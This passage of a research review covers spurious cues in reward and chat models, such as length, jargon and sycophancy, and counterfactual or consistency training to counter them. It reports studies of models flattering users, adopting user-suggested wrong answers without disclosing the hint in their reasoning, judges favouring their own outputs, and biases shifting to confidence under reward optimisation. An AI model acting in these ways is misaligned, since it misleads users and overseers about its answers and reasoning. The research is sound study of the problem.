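They measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the cue, and miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of three human annotators. A model can have the same skew as the annotators and still have 100% miscalibration, if it prefers the longer answer in one half of the pairs and the annotators prefer it in the other half.

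The four reward models had 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters and shared a training set of human preferences. On average, they preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. The models and people both preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time. Across all five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

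Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three proprietary chat models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge which answer was better. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer models may behave differently.

Some of the cues had a visible source in the preference data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The equivalent figure for jargon was only 54.4%, yet in the controlled pairs the reward models preferred jargon more than twice as often as people did. The models had apparently learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance in the data.

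### Training on pairs with the cue added

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the cue. They had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, then fine-tuned the models to keep preferring the other answer. This edit is label-preserving, since the rejected answer is supposed to stay worse. They used between 500 and 1,000 edited pairs per cue.

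Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher, hardly changed. The results differed a lot between cues.

| Cue | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
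| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Miscalibration clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models' overall preference moved closer to people's, but they agreed with people on individual pairs barely more often than before. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the small increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, because the models had not originally favoured these cues more than people did.

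The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. In every edited pair, the worse answer has the cue, so a model can learn to penalise the cue instead of ignoring it. Some labels in the structure pairs may also be wrong. People preferred the structured version of the same answer about nine times in ten, so turning a rejected answer into a list could well make it better than the chosen answer.

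The averages combine all four reward models, so they cannot show whether the benefit changed between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The study also had no baseline fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary comparisons. But ordinary comparisons are unlikely to have cut the preference for jargon by 26 points, because people in that collection slightly favoured jargon.

Training can reduce one model's reliance on several cues at once. Training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the models' skew to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, but also lowered their RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

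### Targeted and untargeted edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that generic counterfactuals can be ineffective because they lack variety, and that edits aimed at a named cue avoid this weakness. They cite Joshi and He on the lack of variety, and Joshi co-wrote both papers. An edit that adds jargon, unlike the crowdworkers' edits, gives the model no reason to neglect the features it leaves unchanged, such as accuracy or relevance.

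The encoder experiments support this argument, since Min and colleagues' targeted swaps weakened the word-overlap cue and the crowdworkers' edits strengthened it. Targeted swaps, however, require someone to identify the cue first.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement by targeting the qualities that should matter. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to list qualities such as factual accuracy and to rewrite an answer so that it is better or worse in one of them. They then trained the reward model to prefer the better version. These are label-flipping edits in the sense that they change what determines an answer's quality.

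A rewrite can also change other features. If Gemini makes an answer about tax clearer and the new version is also longer, training on that pair rewards both clarity and length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach the same two answers to an unrelated question, such as one about gardening, and label the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, but one is still longer, so the reward model learns not to reward length by itself.

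For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)], where *d* is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Of the added pairs, the researchers kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure.

They tested the method on three base models and two reward model designs, one that compares two answers directly and one that scores each answer separately. The table also includes RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons, such as comparisons with answers taken from other questions.

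| Base model and design | Ordinary training, RewardBench accuracy in % | RRM | Causal rubrics | Errors removed, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, scoring | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, comparing | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B, comparing | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 35% |
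| Gemma-2-9B, scoring | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 30% |

These results show no sign that larger models benefit less. In the comparing design, the gain over ordinary training fell from 17 points at 2 billion parameters to 7 at 9 billion, but the smaller model had started close to chance, and the method removed about a third of the errors at both sizes. In the scoring design, the gain was between 6 and 8 points at every size. The advantage over RRM, which partly controls for the effect of added data, was smaller, at 1.1 to 5.5 points.

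Tie pairs were important, as every version that included some kind of tie did better than training on the quality edits alone. The choice of model to write the examples mattered less. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, the 9-billion-parameter reward model still reached 85.2%.

The method also helped against changes that were not specified in training. Srivastava and colleagues used reWordBench, which applies 23 transformations that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. The 9-billion-parameter comparing model did better than the alternatives on 21 of them. But much of this advantage came from higher overall accuracy. The model's accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the transformed examples than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

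### Chat models that should ignore a hint

A chat model can be swayed by the user's opinion as well as by its reward model. Given a multiple-choice question followed by "I think the answer is B", it often chooses B and argues for it without mentioning the hint. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions without a hint, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers when a hint towards a random option was added. Adding the hint preserves the label, which is the model's own original answer, so the method needs no human labels.

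They trained on 10,000 such examples with one kind of hint, a suggested answer, and tested eight other influences. They trained the control model on the same amount of text, using its own answers to questions without hints. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

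| Influence, in % | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (the trained hint) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong label in a worked example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the right answers in worked examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Bets that match their outcomes (Hindsight Neglect) | 34 | 33 | 25 |
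| Wrong earlier answer that the model has to explain | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order in which two answers appear | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one hint clearly helped against most of the others. The usually cited 37% reduction for influences the model wasn't trained on is relative to the original model. Relative to the control, the reduction is a little under 30%.

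Training did not reduce the effect of answer order at all. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore text that points to an answer, but the order of answers involves no such text. Training also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of a question. The benefit therefore extended to other hints but not to irrelevant features in general.

Variety in the edits mattered here too. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 wordings of the hint. With only one wording, the reduction for influences the model wasn't trained on was 20% instead of 37%. The training also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model is supposed to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text exactly.

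### How the benefit changed with size

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to five Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before, in % | After, in % | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 48.9 | 61.7 | 12.8 | 25% |
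| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.1 | 74.0 | 11.9 | 31% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 70.4 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.8 | 79.5 | 11.7 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, size not public | 86.0 | 89.2 | 3.2 | 23% |

Within each Gemma family, the larger model gained slightly fewer points, but a larger share of its failures disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, gained far fewer points, mainly because it had followed fewer hints to begin with. A variant that matches the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, with and without the hint did about as well on the Gemma models but added only 0.7 points for Flash. The benefit may therefore be smaller for the strongest models, but the evidence for this comes from one model from 2025.

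When Irpan and colleagues trained Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed hints more often than before. Training on the model's own answers avoids this problem. Small classifiers had gained from another model's text, but that model was stronger than they were.

Larger reward models also switch to a user's wrong suggestion less often, though training matters at least as much as size. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one that the user suggested. Over four sets of questions, the average was 46% for a Qwen-based model with 0.6 billion parameters and 26% for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Two Llama-based models with 8 billion parameters averaged 29% and 52%. Suppressing an internal direction associated with agreement, which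 is not a form of augmentation, cut the rate by about the same proportion, a quarter, in both Qwen-based models.

### What remains after training

A model that ignores all hints will pass a test in which every hint is wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore tested correct hints as well in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues had compared. Then they took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint towards either the right answer or a different wrong one.

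Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint, correct and wrong, on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and by similar amounts. The drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. Larger models seem to have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, after similar training, agreed less often with a user who was right.

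The training objective explains this, because the target is the answer the model gave without the hint, and that answer is often wrong. In Gemma's training set, 239 hints named the correct answer, and the target contradicted 144 of them. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that took the hint's correctness into account, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When test hints were in the same place, all four methods removed at least 80% of the tendency to follow wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, the two methods that work on a model's internal state removed only 14% to 28%. Chua and colleagues varied the hint's position in training, which would probably have reduced this problem. This is a clear case of masking, because a test that always put the hint first would not have revealed the problem.

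Gupta and colleagues also experimented on a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Earlier work had found that these heads carry information from a hint to the answer. Resetting them to the values they have when there is no hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had left this mechanism in place and mostly reduced the hint information reaching it. Most of the remaining errors came from kinds of hint that were not in the training data, so the result does not mean that the kind of hint used in training still affects answers where the training worked.

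Consistency training can also reinforce a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models that were already sycophantic, and according to Gupta and colleagues' summary, it made them more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues had warned of the general risk, because the method assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent.

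Another problem with reward models is that suppressing one cue may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for length. As the penalty increased, average answers shortened from 204 tokens (word pieces) to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended quiz questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem.

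They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers to one set of prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but length still affected the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and on maths problems all five favoured longer ones.

Neither experiment used counterfactual pairs, but the same thing could happen with them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias was removed or shifted to another feature, because the outcome also depends on the chat model trained against the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their reward models on such a fixed set of pairs.

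Srivastava and colleagues went further and had a chat model write up to 32 answers, from which the reward model picked one. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred their reward model's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%. This supports a real improvement in quality, but it doesn't show whether the chosen answers also became more confident or more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out this kind of shift.

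### Training a model to admit the influence

Counterfactuals can also be used to train a model to disclose a cue's influence without removing that influence. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) has a model answer a question with and without a hint. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the hint and predicts the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the hint changed its answer, then trains on the rewritten text. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's donut was inconsiderate, then states that it will say it wasn't because the user thinks it wasn't.

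Hase and Potts scored how well a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning whether a hint had changed its answer. The score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor detected influence when there was some, and how often it correctly reported none. On kinds of hint that were not in the training data, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% before training. After training, the smaller model scored 61% and the larger one 70%, although a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest.

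This is the largest range of model sizes in any of these experiments, and the benefit did not shrink. The benefit is different, though, because the trained model may defer to users as much as before. How well the method works also depends on the kind of hint. When a hint argued against an option instead of for one, the largest model's score rose only from 53% to 57%, even though Hase and Potts had trained on such hints.

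### Who decides that a cue is spurious

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a model's preference as a fault when it differs from the majority vote of three people, but those votes were often split. Their measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, which implies that the annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs. Another three people would probably have reversed some of the verdicts, so even an excellent reward model would disagree with many of them. This may be one reason miscalibration for length barely fell. For vagueness, about 57% of the votes were unanimous, but Bharadwaj and colleagues cast those votes themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

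Human preference is a reasonable standard for jargon, since readers can tell whether an answer is needlessly technical, but it is a weaker one for flattery. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that learns to score flattery lower agrees with them less and is rated worse. A developer who thinks flattery harms users, including those who enjoy it, would consider the same change an improvement.

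Whether a hint is spurious depends on who gives it. A user who suggests an answer may know the subject, in which case the suggestion is evidence. Chua and colleagues pointed their training hints at random options, so the hints were worthless as evidence. That makes sense for testing resistance to hints, but it teaches a model to treat an expert's opinion like a guess.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, following a policy they developed with domain experts. A person's sex may matter to a question about symptoms, for instance, but not to one about a cover letter. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of answers but widened the differences between groups.

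Demir and colleagues' reward model was part of the problem, because it scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Its scores are also hard to compare between prompts, because adding a constant to every score under one prompt would not change how it ranks the answers. A gap between average scores therefore need not mean that one group gets worse answers. To account for this, the researchers swapped the demographic words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt. They then trained the chat model to close the remaining gap, using only pairs where the demographic difference should not matter. This reduced the differences between groups without lowering quality, and the model still adapted its answers where race or gender was relevant.

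Such a policy is harder to write for the cues that reward models overrate. A numbered list suits a recipe but not a letter of condolence, so no single label for structure could be right for both.

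## What current models do with the old cues when nobody trains them not to

The word "never" doesn't by itself make one sentence contradict another, but BERT and RoBERTa learned to associate it with contradiction when researchers fine-tuned them on datasets containing that pattern. An instruction-tuned model can attempt the same tasks from a written prompt, without training on those datasets, so it may never learn such cues. If it already ignores a cue, augmentation isn't needed to correct for it.

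Schwartz and Stanovsky made this argument in 2022, after questioning whether balancing a dataset by adding or filtering examples can remove every spurious cue. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove this shortcut but leave nothing in the data to learn from.

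Schwartz and Stanovsky proposed using few or no training examples wherever pretrained models already do well. A model that never sees MNLI can't learn how the dataset's crowdworkers tended to write contradictions. They acknowledged that the few worked examples in a prompt may also contain cues, but expected these to cause less trouble when the model's parameters stay fixed. They also warned that a model can pick up cues from its pretraining text, which prompting doesn't prevent.

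### HANS without fine-tuning

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs in which every hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The models had to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Some prompts contained only the task, some added three worked examples drawn at random from MNLI, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows seven of the models, with HANS scores averaged over the set's three kinds of pair.

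| Accuracy in % | MNLI, task only | HANS entailments, task only | HANS non-entailments, task only | Non-entailments, three examples | Non-entailments, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 82.6 | 64.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 23.8 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 56.0 | 40.7 |
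| Llama-2-13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 |

Neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment, so random guessing would get about two thirds of the non-entailments right. Of these models, only GPT-4 did well on both halves of HANS. It got every non-entailment right when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words. A BERT-base that Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned on MNLI got about 10% of these right. Their best debiasing method raised that to 54%, with large differences between runs.

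GPT-4 was less reliable when the hypothesis copied an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it. It got 73.5% of these cases right, and only 61.3% when it reasoned step by step. Gemini-Pro got 48.6%. In one case, the premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and Gemini-Pro's answer was that the professor had recommended them, with written reasoning that described the two sentences as "syntactically identical".

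The results for Llama-2-70B contradict Schwartz and Stanovsky's expectation about worked examples. With three ordinary MNLI pairs in the prompt, its accuracy on non-entailments fell from 43.1% to 2.8%, and it got almost every entailment right. It cannot have been answering "entailment" to everything, because its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 58%. The examples therefore seem to have made it treat shared words as a sign of entailment, although its parameters had not changed.

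Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such cues when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. The three Llama models got worse as they got larger when the prompt included worked examples, but the largest did best of the three when the prompt had none. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, did better than all three under every kind of prompt.

A high score on the non-entailments can also come from a general tendency to answer "no". Mistral-7B got 82% of them right but only 53.5% of the entailments. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) gives a clearer example. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o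 reject more entailments, including correct ones.

Even without the diagrams, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, higher than crowdworkers (76%) and the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large that Tu and colleagues tested (77%). GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models probably score higher, though no known study reports HANS scores for models released in 2026.

There is less evidence on the other challenge sets. No known study tests current prompted models on PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs use nearly identical words, or on the crowdworkers' edited film reviews, though such studies may exist. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest. It tests eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on QQP, the ordinary counterpart of PAWS. All eight were unusually weak at QQP without worked examples, so they might fail PAWS even if they did not rely on word overlap.

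The same paper reversed the labels in the worked examples, but the models kept using the labels in their usual sense. This suggests that a few counterexamples in a prompt may not override an association that a small model learned in pretraining, which was Schwartz and Stanovsky's other worry.

### Negation in otherwise unchanged pairs

Yuan and colleagues also edited MNLI pairs by appending a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. This is a version of the negation test on which RoBERTa had lost 18 points after ordinary training. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 31 points, from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Gemini-Pro's fell by 23 points.

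GPT-4 appeared to rely on negation more than a fine-tuned RoBERTa did, but some of its drop, like RoBERTa's, probably comes from the strangeness of the added text. GPT-4 still lost 18 points when the researchers inserted phrases without a negation, such as "red is red", five times in a row. Some of the negated phrases are also poor tests. For example, no premise about a book or a journey would entail that history never changes, so a strict reader could fairly answer "neutral" when that claim is added to the hypothesis. A better model may be more likely to read the hypothesis that strictly.

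GPT-4 lost only 16 points when the prompt included worked examples with written reasoning. If it had learned a fixed link between negation and contradiction, changing the prompt should not have halved the loss. A better test would add a negation that the premise clearly supports, such as "The children are eating and are not asleep" for a premise about children eating a pizza.

### ChatGPT against a classifier trained on edits

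In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared training a small model with prompting larger ones to detect sexism and hate speech. They trained RoBERTa on original texts alone and on several mixtures of originals and counterfactual edits, some written by people and some by language models. All training sets for a task were the same size, so extra data could not explain any gain. They also prompted ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, with a few worked examples and had them classify the same test texts.

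Training on human edits lowered RoBERTa's score on texts like the training data but raised it on almost all the texts from other sources. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automated edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones. The other automated edits often failed to flip the label, so many were mislabeled.

The prompted Flan-T5 did worse than the best RoBERTa. ChatGPT often did better without any training on the task, especially on HateCheck, a challenge set of short test cases for hate speech detectors. But its results varied a lot between datasets, and it did poorly against the trained models on a sexism dataset of 20,000 labelled texts released after ChatGPT's launch. Sen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training data included the older test sets.

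That suspicion is reasonable but rests largely on one dataset. The newer set may define sexism in a way that happens to suit the trained classifiers. It can't just be harder for every model, because RoBERTa hadn't trained on it either and still did better than ChatGPT.

Nobody fine-tuned ChatGPT for the comparison, so we also don't know whether counterfactual training would have helped it. But in 2023, a RoBERTa trained on good edits could still compete with a prompted model many times its size, and its advantage was clearest on the test data that ChatGPT was least likely to have seen.

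### Fifty findings, tested again

Results for GPT-4 or ChatGPT may no longer hold for their successors. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up, measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line against release date. They counted a finding as expired if the trend's value for the end of September 2026 was a fifth of the original effect or less.

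By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted, and 3 (6%) had strengthened. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025. They therefore came after most of the work on BERT and RoBERTa, and they mainly concern the habits of chat models.

Many of the findings are about ability rather than spurious cues. Newer models can count the letters in a word, do arithmetic in unusual number bases and write a literature review in which most of the references are real. They still have some trouble combining two facts to answer a question and reversing a fact they learned in one direction, but less than before. Counterfactual pairs would not be an obvious remedy for these problems.

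Other findings do involve a feature that should not affect the answer, or at least not by itself.

| Finding | Feature that should not decide the answer | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges prefer their own output | Who wrote the answer | Stronger |
| Praise follows the user's preference | What the user likes | Stronger |
| Judges prefer longer answers | Length | Weaker |
| Social biases | A person's group | Weaker |
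| Models drop a correct answer when challenged | The user's doubt | Expired |
| Models miss facts in the middle of a long text | Position | Expired |
| Models decline to answer more often in Arabic than in English | Language | Expired |
| Models prefer abstracts written by AI | Who wrote the abstract | Expired, with a reversed trend |

Most of the failures of ability that Queen and Zou name disappeared or weakened, but the tendency to favour some numbers when asked for random ones became stronger. Some cues evidently lose influence as models improve, even when nobody edits examples to counter them, while others gain influence.

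The two findings about flattery suggest a reason for the difference. A model that drops a correct answer makes a checkable mistake, so developers can train against it. There is no correct amount of praise for a user's poem, and training on people's preferences may reward more of it. Queen and Zou's results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Social biases weakened even though they also have no simple set of correct answers. However, Gubailovsky reports that one stereotype, the description of Black women as resilient, lasted more than three years.

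Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, objects that a paper from April 2026 drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, by then an outdated model. Most of the HANS scores for prompted models are likewise too old to establish what the models of late 2026 do.

### When preferring one's own answer is a mistake

Self-preference is the clearest case of a cue whose influence seems to grow with model capability. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

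But a strong model's answers are often better than its rivals', so it should often prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified preference from unjustified by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a judge's choice can be checked. Stronger models were better judges, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway.

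Even that may exaggerate the bias. The questions a model answers wrongly are usually hard for it, so it will also judge other answers to them less reliably. It may pick a wrong answer out of uncertainty, regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimates that such uncertainty accounts for about 90% of the effect measured in four earlier papers. Some self-preference remained, but far less than those papers reported.

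Counterfactual pairs could separate these explanations. A researcher could give a judge the same two answers twice, rewording them to hide or imitate the judge's own style without changing their correctness. If the verdict changes, the judge is using the style. If the verdict is wrong both times, the judge probably can't identify the correct answer, and training it to ignore style would not help.

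### Test sets that a model may have seen

HANS and PAWS and their labels have been public since 2019. A model whose training data included them could score well by using memorized answers while still relying on word overlap for new sentences.

The standard check compares test items from before and after a model's training cutoff. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how Jain and colleagues did this with programming problems. DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did sharply worse on problems published after their release or training cutoff. The limited number of problems accounted for only 1 to 1.5% of variation in the scores, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop.

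No known study has tested models on newly written versions of HANS or PAWS to see whether accuracy drops. This would be easy for HANS, whose pairs come from 30 templates, because researchers could write new templates with new words. The existing scores give some evidence against simple recall. GPT-4 got all the non-entailments right in one part of HANS and about three quarters in another, although the labels for both parts are equally public. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well on both. Memorisation could still have raised the scores somewhat, for instance if the model had learned what kind of trick to expect.

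### Failures inside a good average

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) gives separate scores for the two halves of HANS. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.9% of the entailments right but only 42.3% of the non-entailments. Its average of 70.6%, which looks like a large improvement on BERT, hides the gap. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.5% and 43.4%.

Both models scored about 92% or 93% on MNLI, compared with 91% for prompted GPT-4o and 42% to 58% for the prompted Llama-2 models. Models this small had probably trained on MNLI to score so high. If so, these figures count against the idea that scale removes the cue, since a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with about a sixtieth of the parameters got 48.2% of the non-entailments right in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments. The figures also support Schwartz and Stanovsky's case for avoiding fine-tuning, but only comparing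 the same model before and after training could show how much of the reliance came from MNLI.

Averages over models can also hide failures in individual models. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired when the trend across their 20 models falls low enough, even if the effect is still strong in some of them. Someone who uses one of those models needs the result for that model.

### A cue that returns in other words

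A model may ignore a cue under the prompt that researchers usually test and follow it under another. On HANS pairs with rearranged words, Llama-2-70B got 40.7% of the non-entailments right when given only the task, 3.6% with three worked examples and 69.7% with step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the prompt, a researcher could have reported that the model relied on word overlap almost completely or only moderately.

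Average accuracy may not reveal this sensitivity. *Say It Another Way (2025)* paraphrased the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. The best model tested, Gemma3-12B, scored 82.5% on the original BBQ questions and 82.0% and 81.4% on two sets of paraphrases. On MMLU, its score fell by one to two points. Yet particular kinds of paraphrase changed its answers to individual questions. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so a model can keep a stable average and still rely on a stereotype when a question is worded a certain way.

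The finding that models drop correct answers when challenged may be another example, since it no longer held in Queen and Zou's retest. But in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 usually gave the false answer when a new source contradicted its previous answer, even about famous facts. Newer models apparently keep their correct answers far more often when a user doubts them than when a document contradicts them. Deferring to a document is sometimes right, so the second result is not necessarily a fault. But a test that used only user doubt would overstate how firmly a model holds to its answers.

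### Tests that hide part of the input

Researchers can also look for cues by removing the part of the input that is supposed to determine the answer. In natural language inference, they hide the premise and have the model predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only network got most ordinary SNLI pairs right, so the hypotheses must contain strong cues. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a related test in which researchers pretrained models on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning, the models still did well on standard tasks, so those tasks can largely be solved without word order.

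Such results show that a model can predict answers from part of the input, but they do not prove that a model given the whole input ignores the rest, because both parts can point to the same answer and the model may use both. The crowdworkers' edited premises allow a check. On these, the hypothesis-only network did far worse than chance, while BERT, trained on about as many ordinary pairs but with the premises visible, got just over half right. If BERT had ignored the premises, it should have scored about as badly as the network, so it was evidently using them, though not well enough to overcome the cues every time.

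Success without the premise means something different when a model has only been prompted. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that in SNLI the words "cat" and "sleeping" tend to go with contradiction, simply because of the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. General knowledge gives no reason to expect this, so a prompted model that sees only the hypothesis "A cat is sleeping" and leans towards contradiction has probably seen SNLI, or something derived from it, in training. To find out whether the cue still matters when the premise is visible, researchers would have to pair that hypothesis with a premise in which a cat is asleep, then compare the model's probabilities with those it gives when both sentences mention a dog instead.
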